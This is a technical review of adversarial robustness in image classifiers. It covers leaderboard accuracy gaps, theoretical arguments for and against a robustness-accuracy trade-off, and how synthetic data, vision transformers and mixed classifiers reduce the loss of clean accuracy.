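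Bunzel's ImageNet average appears to include a model with no defence. Bunzel counts 30 robust models, but Croce and colleagues list 29 defended models and the undefended ResNet-50. The 29 have a mean clean accuracy of 73.01%, and adding the ResNet-50 raises it to 73.12%, which is Bunzel's figure. Its inclusion would also explain why one supposedly robust model is 0.39 points more accurate than its matched baseline. Without the ResNet-50, the mean gap to a matched baseline grows from 8.5 to 8.8 points.

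The CIFAR-10 average includes five defences that attacks have reduced to a robust accuracy of 7.40% or less. These models lost clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness, so they aren't evidence of how much accuracy robust models lose. Excluding them changes the mean gap to the best undefended model only from 12.01 to 12.08 points, because their clean accuracies are close to those of the other entries.

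One certified model, the small network with 44.73% clean accuracy, affects the average more than all five failed defences together. Its gap of −54.77 points is the largest for CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, and the next-largest is −20.59. Removing only this model lowers the mean gap to 11.57 points.

Bunzel also credits the smallest gaps to the wrong models. The smallest gap on CIFAR-10, −4.27, matches the 95.23% clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing, which mixes a robust network with a more accurate one. Bunzel attributes it in the text to MixedNUTS, another mixed classifier, whose clean accuracy of 95.19% gives a gap of −4.31. On ImageNet, the smallest gap, −1.02, fits MixedNUTS, which has 81.48% clean accuracy against a reference of 82.50%. Bunzel credits it to a ConvNeXt-B network with 75.90% clean accuracy.

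Some figure captions contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the maximum clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, but their mean is 87.49%. Another gives 93.58% as the undefended ImageNet reference, but the best result in the tables is 91.00%. The captions may describe an earlier version of the data. The tables are more reliable, because recalculating the mean clean accuracies from the leaderboard entries gives the same results for CIFAR-100 and for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models.

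Two of the undefended references are also doubtful. Bunzel gives 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, but uses 96.00% for WideResNet-28-10, a 2016 model. Only one robust model is from 2018, so this barely affects the average. The second doubtful reference is the best model without extra training data, which has exactly the same accuracy as the best model overall on all three datasets. On ImageNet that model is CoCa, which was trained on very large collections of outside images. Bunzel warns that the filter relies on Papers with Code's labels, which may be wrong. The gap to the best undefended model therefore partly reflects a difference in training data.

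### Why is the gap larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet?

This is partly because there is more error to begin with. For each CIFAR dataset, the comparison below pairs Bunzel's undefended WideResNet-28-10 reference with the most robust entry of the same design.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended clean accuracy | 96.00% | 80.75% |
| Robust model's clean accuracy | 92.16% | 73.85% |
| Gap | −3.8 | −6.9 |
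| Clean error, undefended → robust | 4.00% → 7.84% | 19.25% → 26.15% |
| Increase in clean error | 96% | 36% |

The accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 is almost twice as large in percentage points, but much smaller relative to the undefended network's errors. Both measures are valid, but the claim that robust models lose more accuracy on harder datasets is true only in percentage points.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) merged some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a single "other" class, leaving between two and ten labels. Over 20 random orderings of the classes, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Networks with two or four labels were clearly more robust than those with ten, but networks with six were only slightly more robust.

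*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the same trend for handwritten digits. Classifiers with more digit classes were easier to fool, even when each was trained on 10,000 images in total. The experiment used only the one-step attack, so it is weaker evidence.

Both experiments measure robustness, but the question here is about clean accuracy. With fewer classes, an attacker has fewer wrong answers to aim for, so robust accuracy could rise even if the loss of clean accuracy stayed the same.

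*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) provides more direct evidence. It introduced a form of adversarial training that needs less computation and reuses each batch of images several times. Increasing the number of repeats made the networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, and they lost more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 has both more classes and fewer training images per class, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

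Robust networks may have particular trouble with classes that look alike, such as maples and oaks, because a network that has to ignore small changes could lose the details that separate them. CIFAR-100 can be used to test this, because its 100 classes form 20 groups of five related classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) used 20 classes from four of these groups and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group. The robust ResNet-18 scored 87.94% and the undefended one 90.93%, a gap of only 3 points.

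This fits the idea that many of a robust network's extra mistakes are between similar classes, but that study's default training budget was 2/255, which would make the gap smaller anyway. A better test would be to train both kinds of network at 8/255 and compare the gap on exact classes with the gap on groups of classes.

With exact matches only, the mean gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and about 8.8 on ImageNet. The number of classes can't fully explain these differences, because ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and a smaller gap. The gap is larger on datasets with fewer training images per class, which number about 5,000, 500 and 1,280 respectively. With three datasets, that could easily be a coincidence, and ImageNet's perturbation budget is also half as large.

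ImageNet's larger images are another difference, and their effect is hard to predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher resolution makes networks easier to fool. But in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein found that enlarging the test images improved both clean and robust accuracy, up to a point, in networks they had already trained to be robust.

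The ImageNet gap also depends on choices unrelated to the classes. Singh and colleagues changed the first stage of a small transformer so that it shrinks the picture over several layers instead of one. Clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.5% and robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1%. The same change to a ConvNeXt network added only 0.3 points to clean accuracy and 0.9 to robust accuracy. AdvXL made much larger gains with the same 1,000 classes and 4/255 budget, so at least part of the gap on the current leaderboard reflects the size of the networks and their training data.

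## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust classifiers usually make more errors on unaltered images than undefended ones do, but they may not have to. Theorists have constructed some datasets on which the drop in accuracy is unavoidable and others on which it disappears with enough training examples. Nobody has shown which kind photographs resemble, though experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that limited training data causes at least part of the drop.

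### A dataset with an unavoidable trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that robustness must reduce accuracy. It describes an artificial dataset with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each example is a list of numbers called features.

- The first feature is strong. It equals the correct class with probability p, say 95%, and the opposite class otherwise.
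- The other d features are weak. Each one equals the correct class multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

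Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting all the weak features by this amount moves their average to 0.03 on the wrong side, so the weak-feature classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because reversing it would require a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

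Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

where δ is the clean error we are willing to accept, not a change to the image. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

| Clean accuracy, at least | Robust accuracy, at most |
|---|---|
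| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The limit exists because an attacked example of one class looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier cannot label both correctly.

In 50 of every 1,000 unaltered examples, the strong feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 10 mistakes per 1,000, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 10 of these 50 conflicts, or 20%. Under attack, the features conflict in the other 950 examples, where the strong feature is right and the classifier has to follow it to answer correctly. It still does so at most 20% of the time, so it classifies at most 190 of the 1,000 examples correctly.

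This count leaves out the examples where both kinds of feature point to the same class. For the full proof, let A be the share of those examples in which the classifier answers against both, and let B be the share of conflicts in which it follows the strong feature. Then

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

robust accuracy ≤ (1 − p)A + pB.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB. This is at least (1 − p)A + pB whenever p is at least one half, so robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

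The proof covers every classifier, with any amount of training data, but it depends on strong assumptions about the data. The robust feature has to be wrong some of the time, and the attacker has to be able to completely reverse every feature that could correct it. The theorem does not apply if photographs contain another robust clue for the remaining 5% of cases, or if the budget is less than 2η.

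### Unequal noise can have the same effect

The trade-off can also arise with less unusual data. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies two classes whose features follow bell curves, with an ℓ2 limit on the attacker. In this setting, training for robustness can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

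When the features are independent, the most accurate classifier gives each a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier adds a constant τ, which grows with the strength of the attack, to every variance before dividing. This hardly changes the weight of a noisy feature, but it greatly reduces the weight of a feature with a small mean and little noise.

For example, let the first feature have a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.2, Kumano's formulas give these results:

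| Weights chosen for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 67.2% |
| Robust accuracy | 91.8% | 82.5% |

If both features were equally noisy, the two classifiers would be identical and robustness would cost nothing.

Deng and Tian, in *Towards Understanding the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, find a similar conflict when a classifier separates two round clouds of points, one more spread out than the other. The straight boundary with the lowest clean error is parallel to the one with the lowest robust error but in a different place, so no straight boundary minimizes both. In their examples, moving from the first boundary towards the second lowers robust error steeply and raises clean error only gradually.

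### Do real images contain fragile features?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs do contain something like the weak features. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from a picture, and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct class. A useful feature is fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's terms, if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the budget.

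They tested whether a network could learn from fragile features alone:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly so that an undefended network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the changed picture "cat".
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset of such pictures, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

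The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad categories such as dogs and birds, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

One objection is that the changes in step 2 might add a little robust information about the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh, who found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely avoids the problem by giving all images of a class the same wrong label, so that every dog is labelled "cat", for instance. A network that relies on the visible features will then call dogs cats on the test set and be wrong, while one that relies on the fragile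 features can be right. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

They also did the reverse, rebuilding each training picture so that it kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they rebuilt the pictures from an undefended network's features instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

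These experiments are strong evidence that undefended networks use fragile features and that these features help classify new images. They don't show that every adversarial example exploits such features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some that don't.

Giving up fragile features may not lower accuracy, because robust features might provide the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset where ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. The trade-off is unavoidable only if some pictures can't be classified correctly without fragile features.

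Tsipras and colleagues looked for this conflict in handwritten 5s and 7s. They trained linear classifiers on the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, then added less correlated pixels. Beyond a certain point, the added pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as in their artificial dataset. But a neural network might find robust features that a linear classifier misses, because a linear classifier can only add up weighted pixel values. Their network for all ten digits had 99.31% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 99.36% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%.

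### Are different classes too close together?

In the datasets of Tsipras and Kumano, the classes overlap because noise can make an example of one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes are well separated. If two pictures from different classes are further apart than twice the budget, no picture is within the budget of both, so one classifier can label both correctly under any allowed perturbation.

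The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances found between any picture and a training picture of another class, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Twice the budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

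These figures exclude a few images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, they left out three such pairs and two noisy images.

They then prove that when classes are this far apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from a picture to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. On CIFAR-10, an unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and, going by the table, at least 54/255 from any other. After a change of 8/255, the picture is at most 8/255 from its own class and at least 46/255 from the others, so the classifier picks the same class.

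Building this classifier requires knowing every possible picture of every class. A developer has only 50,000 training pictures, and a new picture of a dog may be closer in pixel values to a training picture of a frog than to any training picture of a dog. The proof doesn't show how to learn the classifier from examples.

The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two CIFAR-10 pictures are far apart in ℓ∞ distance if just one of their 3,072 values differs enough, and almost any two different photographs would differ that much in at least one value.

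In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, examples from different classes would also be more than twice the budget apart, even though the trade-off is unavoidable there. If we drew 60,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 30 times that threshold. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that these classes are not separated in principle, because the noise can take any value, but measuring a finite sample would not reveal this. They acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images.

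Yang and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network can be both accurate and robust. They trained one on data that included the CIFAR-10 test images, and it classified 100.00% of those images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. This shows that networks of this size can represent a robust solution for CIFAR-10. It doesn't show how they would perform on new images, because the network could have memorised the answers.

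A network adversarially trained on only the training set was much less robust on test images. It classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.51% of attacked test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.84% on training images and 83.51% on test images, a gap of 16.33 points, compared with 6.19 points for the undefended network.

Part of that failure is avoidable. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. This raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so the original network had not reached an unavoidable limit. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved both measures for TRADES but slightly lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

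Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) uses artificial data with both simple and complex features. At larger budgets, a fully robust classifier has to use both kinds, but adversarial training produced networks whose clean and robust accuracy were both 50%, no better than guessing.

### Why robustness can need more examples

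In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that a training set large enough for accuracy can be much too small for robustness. They use two Gaussian classes with opposite means and equal noise in all d features. At the noise level they choose, a single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. With a per-pixel budget of ε, robustness takes about ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method.

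The reason is that errors in the learned weights help an attacker much more than they harm clean accuracy. Suppose we reverse the signs of the training examples from class −1, then use the average of all the examples as the weights of a linear classifier. Noise in the examples makes every weight slightly wrong. These errors mostly cancel on an unaltered picture, but the attacker can choose the direction of each pixel's change, so the damage is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the first section.

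For example, take 10,000 features with means of ±1, noise with a standard deviation of 6, and a budget of 0.25:

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Typical score without an attack | Largest reduction by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 10,000 | 12,100 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 10,000 | 4,500 |

Here, a positive score counts as correct. When the classifier is trained on one example, it labels more than 99% of unaltered pictures correctly, but most attacks succeed. Almost no attacks succeed when it is trained on nine examples.

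The extra data is not always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues also study examples whose features are all exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for both accuracy and robustness. This may help explain why robustness is easier on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. Adding a similar rounding step to networks greatly reduced the number of training digits they needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

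This account explains low robust accuracy better than the loss of clean accuracy. On the bell-shaped dataset, a classifier reaches high clean accuracy after one training example, and Tsipras and colleagues note that with unlimited data it can be both accurate and robust.

More data may not help if small perturbations can erase the information it adds. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a toy model in which some training examples are hard because their signal is weaker than the attacker's budget. In this model, adding more hard examples raises an adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers its robust accuracy.

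### How correct examples can raise clean error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain how robust training can raise clean error even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists. More than one solution can fit the training examples, and adding altered copies of those examples can change which one the learning method finds.

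They illustrate this with a linear rule that predicts a number from three features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the learning method always picks the smallest weights that fit its examples.

1. The first example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. It determines only the third weight, so the method sets the other two to zero and learns (0, 0, 1).
2. We add a second example, (1, 1, 0), also with its correct value of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

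The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second was correct and is now wrong. Whether this reduces the average error depends on how much each feature varies in new data. If the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error was 1 × 1² = 1 before the second example. Adding that example nearly tripled the error, to 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75, even though the example is correct.

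Adversarial training adds altered pictures with correct labels, which can still reduce accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a staircase-shaped curve. An ordinary fit to a few points on the curve is a straight line that follows the overall slope well. Adding slightly shifted copies of the points forces the fit to be flat on each observed step, which bends it far from the staircase elsewhere.

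In the linear case, the problem disappears once the examples cover every direction, because they determine all the weights. Extra examples also do not reduce accuracy if every direction varies equally in new data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images. This is the most direct evidence that limited data causes part of the loss of accuracy.

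Their argument assumes that an accurate and robust classifier exists. They give human vision as an example, because people barely notice the allowed changes. Tsipras and colleagues object that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. So human vision is good evidence that a classifier can be both robust and highly accurate, but not that a robust classifier can match the 99.50% clean accuracy of the best undefended CIFAR-10 model.

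### Does the usual definition create a conflict?

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues attribute part of the trade-off to how researchers define robust error for training. The usual loss trains a network to give the same probabilities for every version of an image within the perturbation budget, even where the correct probabilities change.

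Suppose a blurry picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and a small change makes "dog" 60% likely. A perfect classifier would give "dog" 50% for the original and 60% for the altered version. The usual loss counts the difference between the 60% and the original 50% as an error, so minimising it favours a classifier that changes its answer too slowly from one picture to the next.

Pang and colleagues propose defining robust error by comparing the network's probabilities for the altered picture with the correct probabilities for that altered picture. A perfectly accurate classifier then has zero robust error. In a test with a single input number and 60,000 examples, training with this definition recovered the correct probabilities almost exactly, while training with the usual definition gave a curve that was too smooth.

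When the loss is a true distance between probabilities, the two kinds of robust error satisfy

|usual error − C| ≤ new error ≤ usual error + C

where C is the average, over all pictures, of the largest change in the correct probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error to C can therefore help, but reducing it further forces the new error up.

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues train with a substitute based on squared differences. Reducing this substitute lowers only an upper limit on the new error, which does not guarantee that a network learns the correct probabilities.

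The definition matters more when changes within the budget affect the correct answer more often. If Yang and colleagues are right that classes are well separated, and the labels are certain, C is close to zero and the usual definition creates hardly any conflict. It matters mainly for ambiguous images and for images whose correct class can change within the budget.

### How far does a robust boundary have to move?

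Another possible cause is that the classifiers are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise a result by Nakkiran in which no linear classifier can have both low clean error and low robust error on a particular task. Nakkiran suggests that a more complex classifier would avoid the problem. (They describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers too, but that proof covers every classifier.)

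In October 2026 Morris and colleagues proved a limit on the loss for two-class problems when the classifier can have any shape. They compare the most robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' decision boundaries is at most a constant times

- √ε, if the Bayes boundary may have corners
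- ε, if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

They also assume that the probabilities of the two classes change steadily across the boundary.

This limits how far the boundary moves rather than the clean error itself, but a small move should add very little error. Both classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so choosing the less likely one there adds little error. If the boundary moves by a distance w, the extra clean error should be roughly proportional to w², and therefore to ε² for a smooth boundary.

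This is consistent with the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, where a tiny budget has a large effect, because the two setups differ. Tsipras and colleagues spread the same information over more and more features, so the budget needed to reverse it keeps shrinking, while Morris and colleagues keep the number of features fixed as the budget shrinks.

For images, the new limit is uninformative because the constant in the smooth case grows in proportion to the number of features, which is large. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 features, and multiplying this by 8/255 gives about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the theorem doesn't restrict where the boundary can be.

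The theorem's version for finite training sets needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The theorem shows that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy much when the budget is small enough for the number of features, but 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is far outside the range where it gives a useful guarantee.

### What would distinguish the explanations?

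It would be most useful to measure how clean error changes as the training set grows. If the lost accuracy comes from limited data, a robust network should eventually catch up with an undefended one. If some images can be classified only with fragile features, the robust network's clean error should level off while the undefended network's keeps falling.

More training data can either increase or reduce the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank with more data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, and that the loss appeared only as the training set grew. Both patterns can occur on the same dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Min and others in which the loss first grows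 with more data and then shrinks to nothing if the attacker is weak. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

A decisive experiment would therefore need far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Researchers could build a growing collection of new, correctly labelled photographs and, at each size, train one network normally and another adversarially on the same images. They would need to keep the perturbation budget fixed and use networks large enough to fit the attacked training images, so that limited capacity could not explain any difference in accuracy.

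They should also compare the ratio of the two clean errors, because the gap in percentage points could shrink just from both networks approaching 100% accuracy. If the errors fell from 10% and 5% to 2% and 1%, the gap would shrink from 5 points to 1, but the robust network would still make twice as many mistakes as the other.

If the robust network's clean error levelled off above the undefended network's, researchers could next remove pictures that people find ambiguous or whose correct class can change within the budget. If the gap then disappeared, the definition of robustness would be its likely cause. If the gap remained on pictures that people classify easily before and after the attack, it would be the best evidence yet that accuracy depends on fragile features.

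## What has reduced the cost, and where might progress stop?

Adversarially trained networks lose much less clean accuracy when developers add millions of synthetic images to the training set. Larger networks and newer designs have reduced the loss further. On CIFAR-10, a 2025 network reaches 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, both higher than the leaderboard's top model. New training objectives have helped much less. Further gains look likely to require a lot of computation, and some of the remaining robust error may be impossible to remove because some attacks change what the picture shows.

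### Synthetic training images

Most synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Once trained, they can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears. For CIFAR-10, developers usually train the diffusion model on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. They then generate millions of labelled images of cats, ships and trucks, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise its training set.

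Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied only the share of synthetic images in training to measure its effect. They tested robust accuracy with a forty-step attack at 8/255.

| Synthetic share of training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
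| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points. The gain would probably be smaller for most other networks, because this one was a vision transformer, which overfits small datasets easily. Leaving out the real photographs made almost no difference, presumably because the diffusion model had already learned from them.

Training on more synthetic images raises both clean and robust accuracy, with diminishing returns. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 50,000, 200,000 and 1 million synthetic images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.70% to 85.61% and then 86.30%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.18% to 58.62% and then 59.74%.

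The quality of the synthetic images also matters. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found that images from diffusion models helped significantly more than images from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator. Diffusion models have since improved. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 88.74% clean and 66.11% robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used the same design and length of training, but with only 50 million images from a newer diffusion model, and reached 93.25% and 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside data by 8.03 points, to 42.67%.

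Some of these gains may not carry over to new photographs, because Pan and colleagues found that large collections of synthetic images contain close matches to the test images.

A diffusion model's internal features can also help train a robust classifier. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give a diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each training picture and record its intermediate features. They then train the classifier so that its features for the attacked picture, after passing through a small conversion network, point in a similar direction. For a WideResNet-28-10 also trained on synthetic images, this slightly raised clean accuracy, from 92.44% to 93.17%, and robust accuracy, from 67.31% to 67.86%. A simple classifier trained on the diffusion features withstood small changes better than an ordinary network did,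 but it still needed adversarial training to compete at the usual budget.

### Larger networks and vision transformers

RobustBench lists two sets of 2021 models that show the effect of network size, because the networks in each set share one training recipe. The table gives clean accuracy, then best-known robust accuracy.

| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
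| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% / 56.66% | 87.35% / 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 87.50% / 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% / 64.20% | 88.74% / 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% / 64.58% | – |

WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights, about seven times as many as WideResNet-28-10. With either recipe, it gains about 1.2 points of clean accuracy and roughly 3 points of robust accuracy. The still larger WideResNet-106-16 gains only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy.

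More recently, changing the network design has helped. WideResNets are convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches, here of 2 by 2 pixels, and lets each patch use information from all the others. Earlier attempts to make transformers robust on CIFAR-10 fell short of WideResNets, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They trained transformers on the same 50 million synthetic images that *Better Diffusion Models* used.

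| Network | Weights | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The first two rows make the transformer look slightly better than it is, because Wu and colleagues trained it with a robustness weight of 3 in the TRADES loss, while the WideResNet was trained with a weight of 5. With a weight of 5, ViT-B/2 had 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy, almost the same as the WideResNet. Most of its 1.1-point lead in clean accuracy therefore came from the lower weight, but matching a network three times its size is still an advance.

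The transformer in the last row, which isn't on the RobustBench leaderboard, is more impressive. It beats the leading CIFAR-10 model there by 2.08 points of clean accuracy and 1.26 points of robust accuracy, even though the leading model was trained on more varied and more realistic synthetic images. The transformer's clean accuracy is 3.7 points below that of the best undefended model, compared with 5.8 points for the leading model. On CIFAR-100, a ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, against 75.22% and 42.67% for the best WideResNet, but the ViT was also trained for three times as long.

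Wu and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from their choice of optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. Switching a WideResNet to the same optimiser changed its accuracies by only about 0.1 points.

### New training objectives

Changes to the loss function have produced much smaller gains. Wang and colleagues, who found that full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary add almost no robustness, built a training method on that finding. *Robust Alignment* weakens the attack on those images and adds a term to the loss:

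1. Make two altered copies of a training picture, for example by cropping or flipping it.
2. Attack each copy, then blend the two attacked pictures in some proportion.
3. Penalise the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

This is meant to let the network's internal response vary with the perturbation, as long as its final prediction stays the same. The table compares the method with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, without synthetic images. It gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

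| Network | Ordinary adversarial training | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |

Both measures improve, which moving along an existing trade-off curve would not achieve. But Cons-AT, an earlier method that also compares altered copies of a picture, reached 83.42% clean accuracy and 47.72% robust accuracy with the ResNet-18. The new method beats it by 0.27 points on clean accuracy and 0.22 points on robust accuracy, about as much as results vary between training runs. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues added their method to ReBAT, a stronger starting point, and raised a similar network's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and its robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

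Synthetic images have improved the same WideResNet far more than better objectives have. With 20 million of them, it reaches 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. Combining the two might improve these results further, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Developers can also leave both networks as they are and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, start from a weighted average:

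mixed probability = (1 − α) × accurate network's probability + α × robust network's probability

Suppose α is 0.6 and the picture shows a cat. Without an attack, the accurate network gives "cat" 100%, while the robust network wrongly ranks "dog" first, with 45% to 35% for "cat". The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.35, or 61%, and "dog" 0.6 × 0.45, or 27%, so it classifies the picture correctly.

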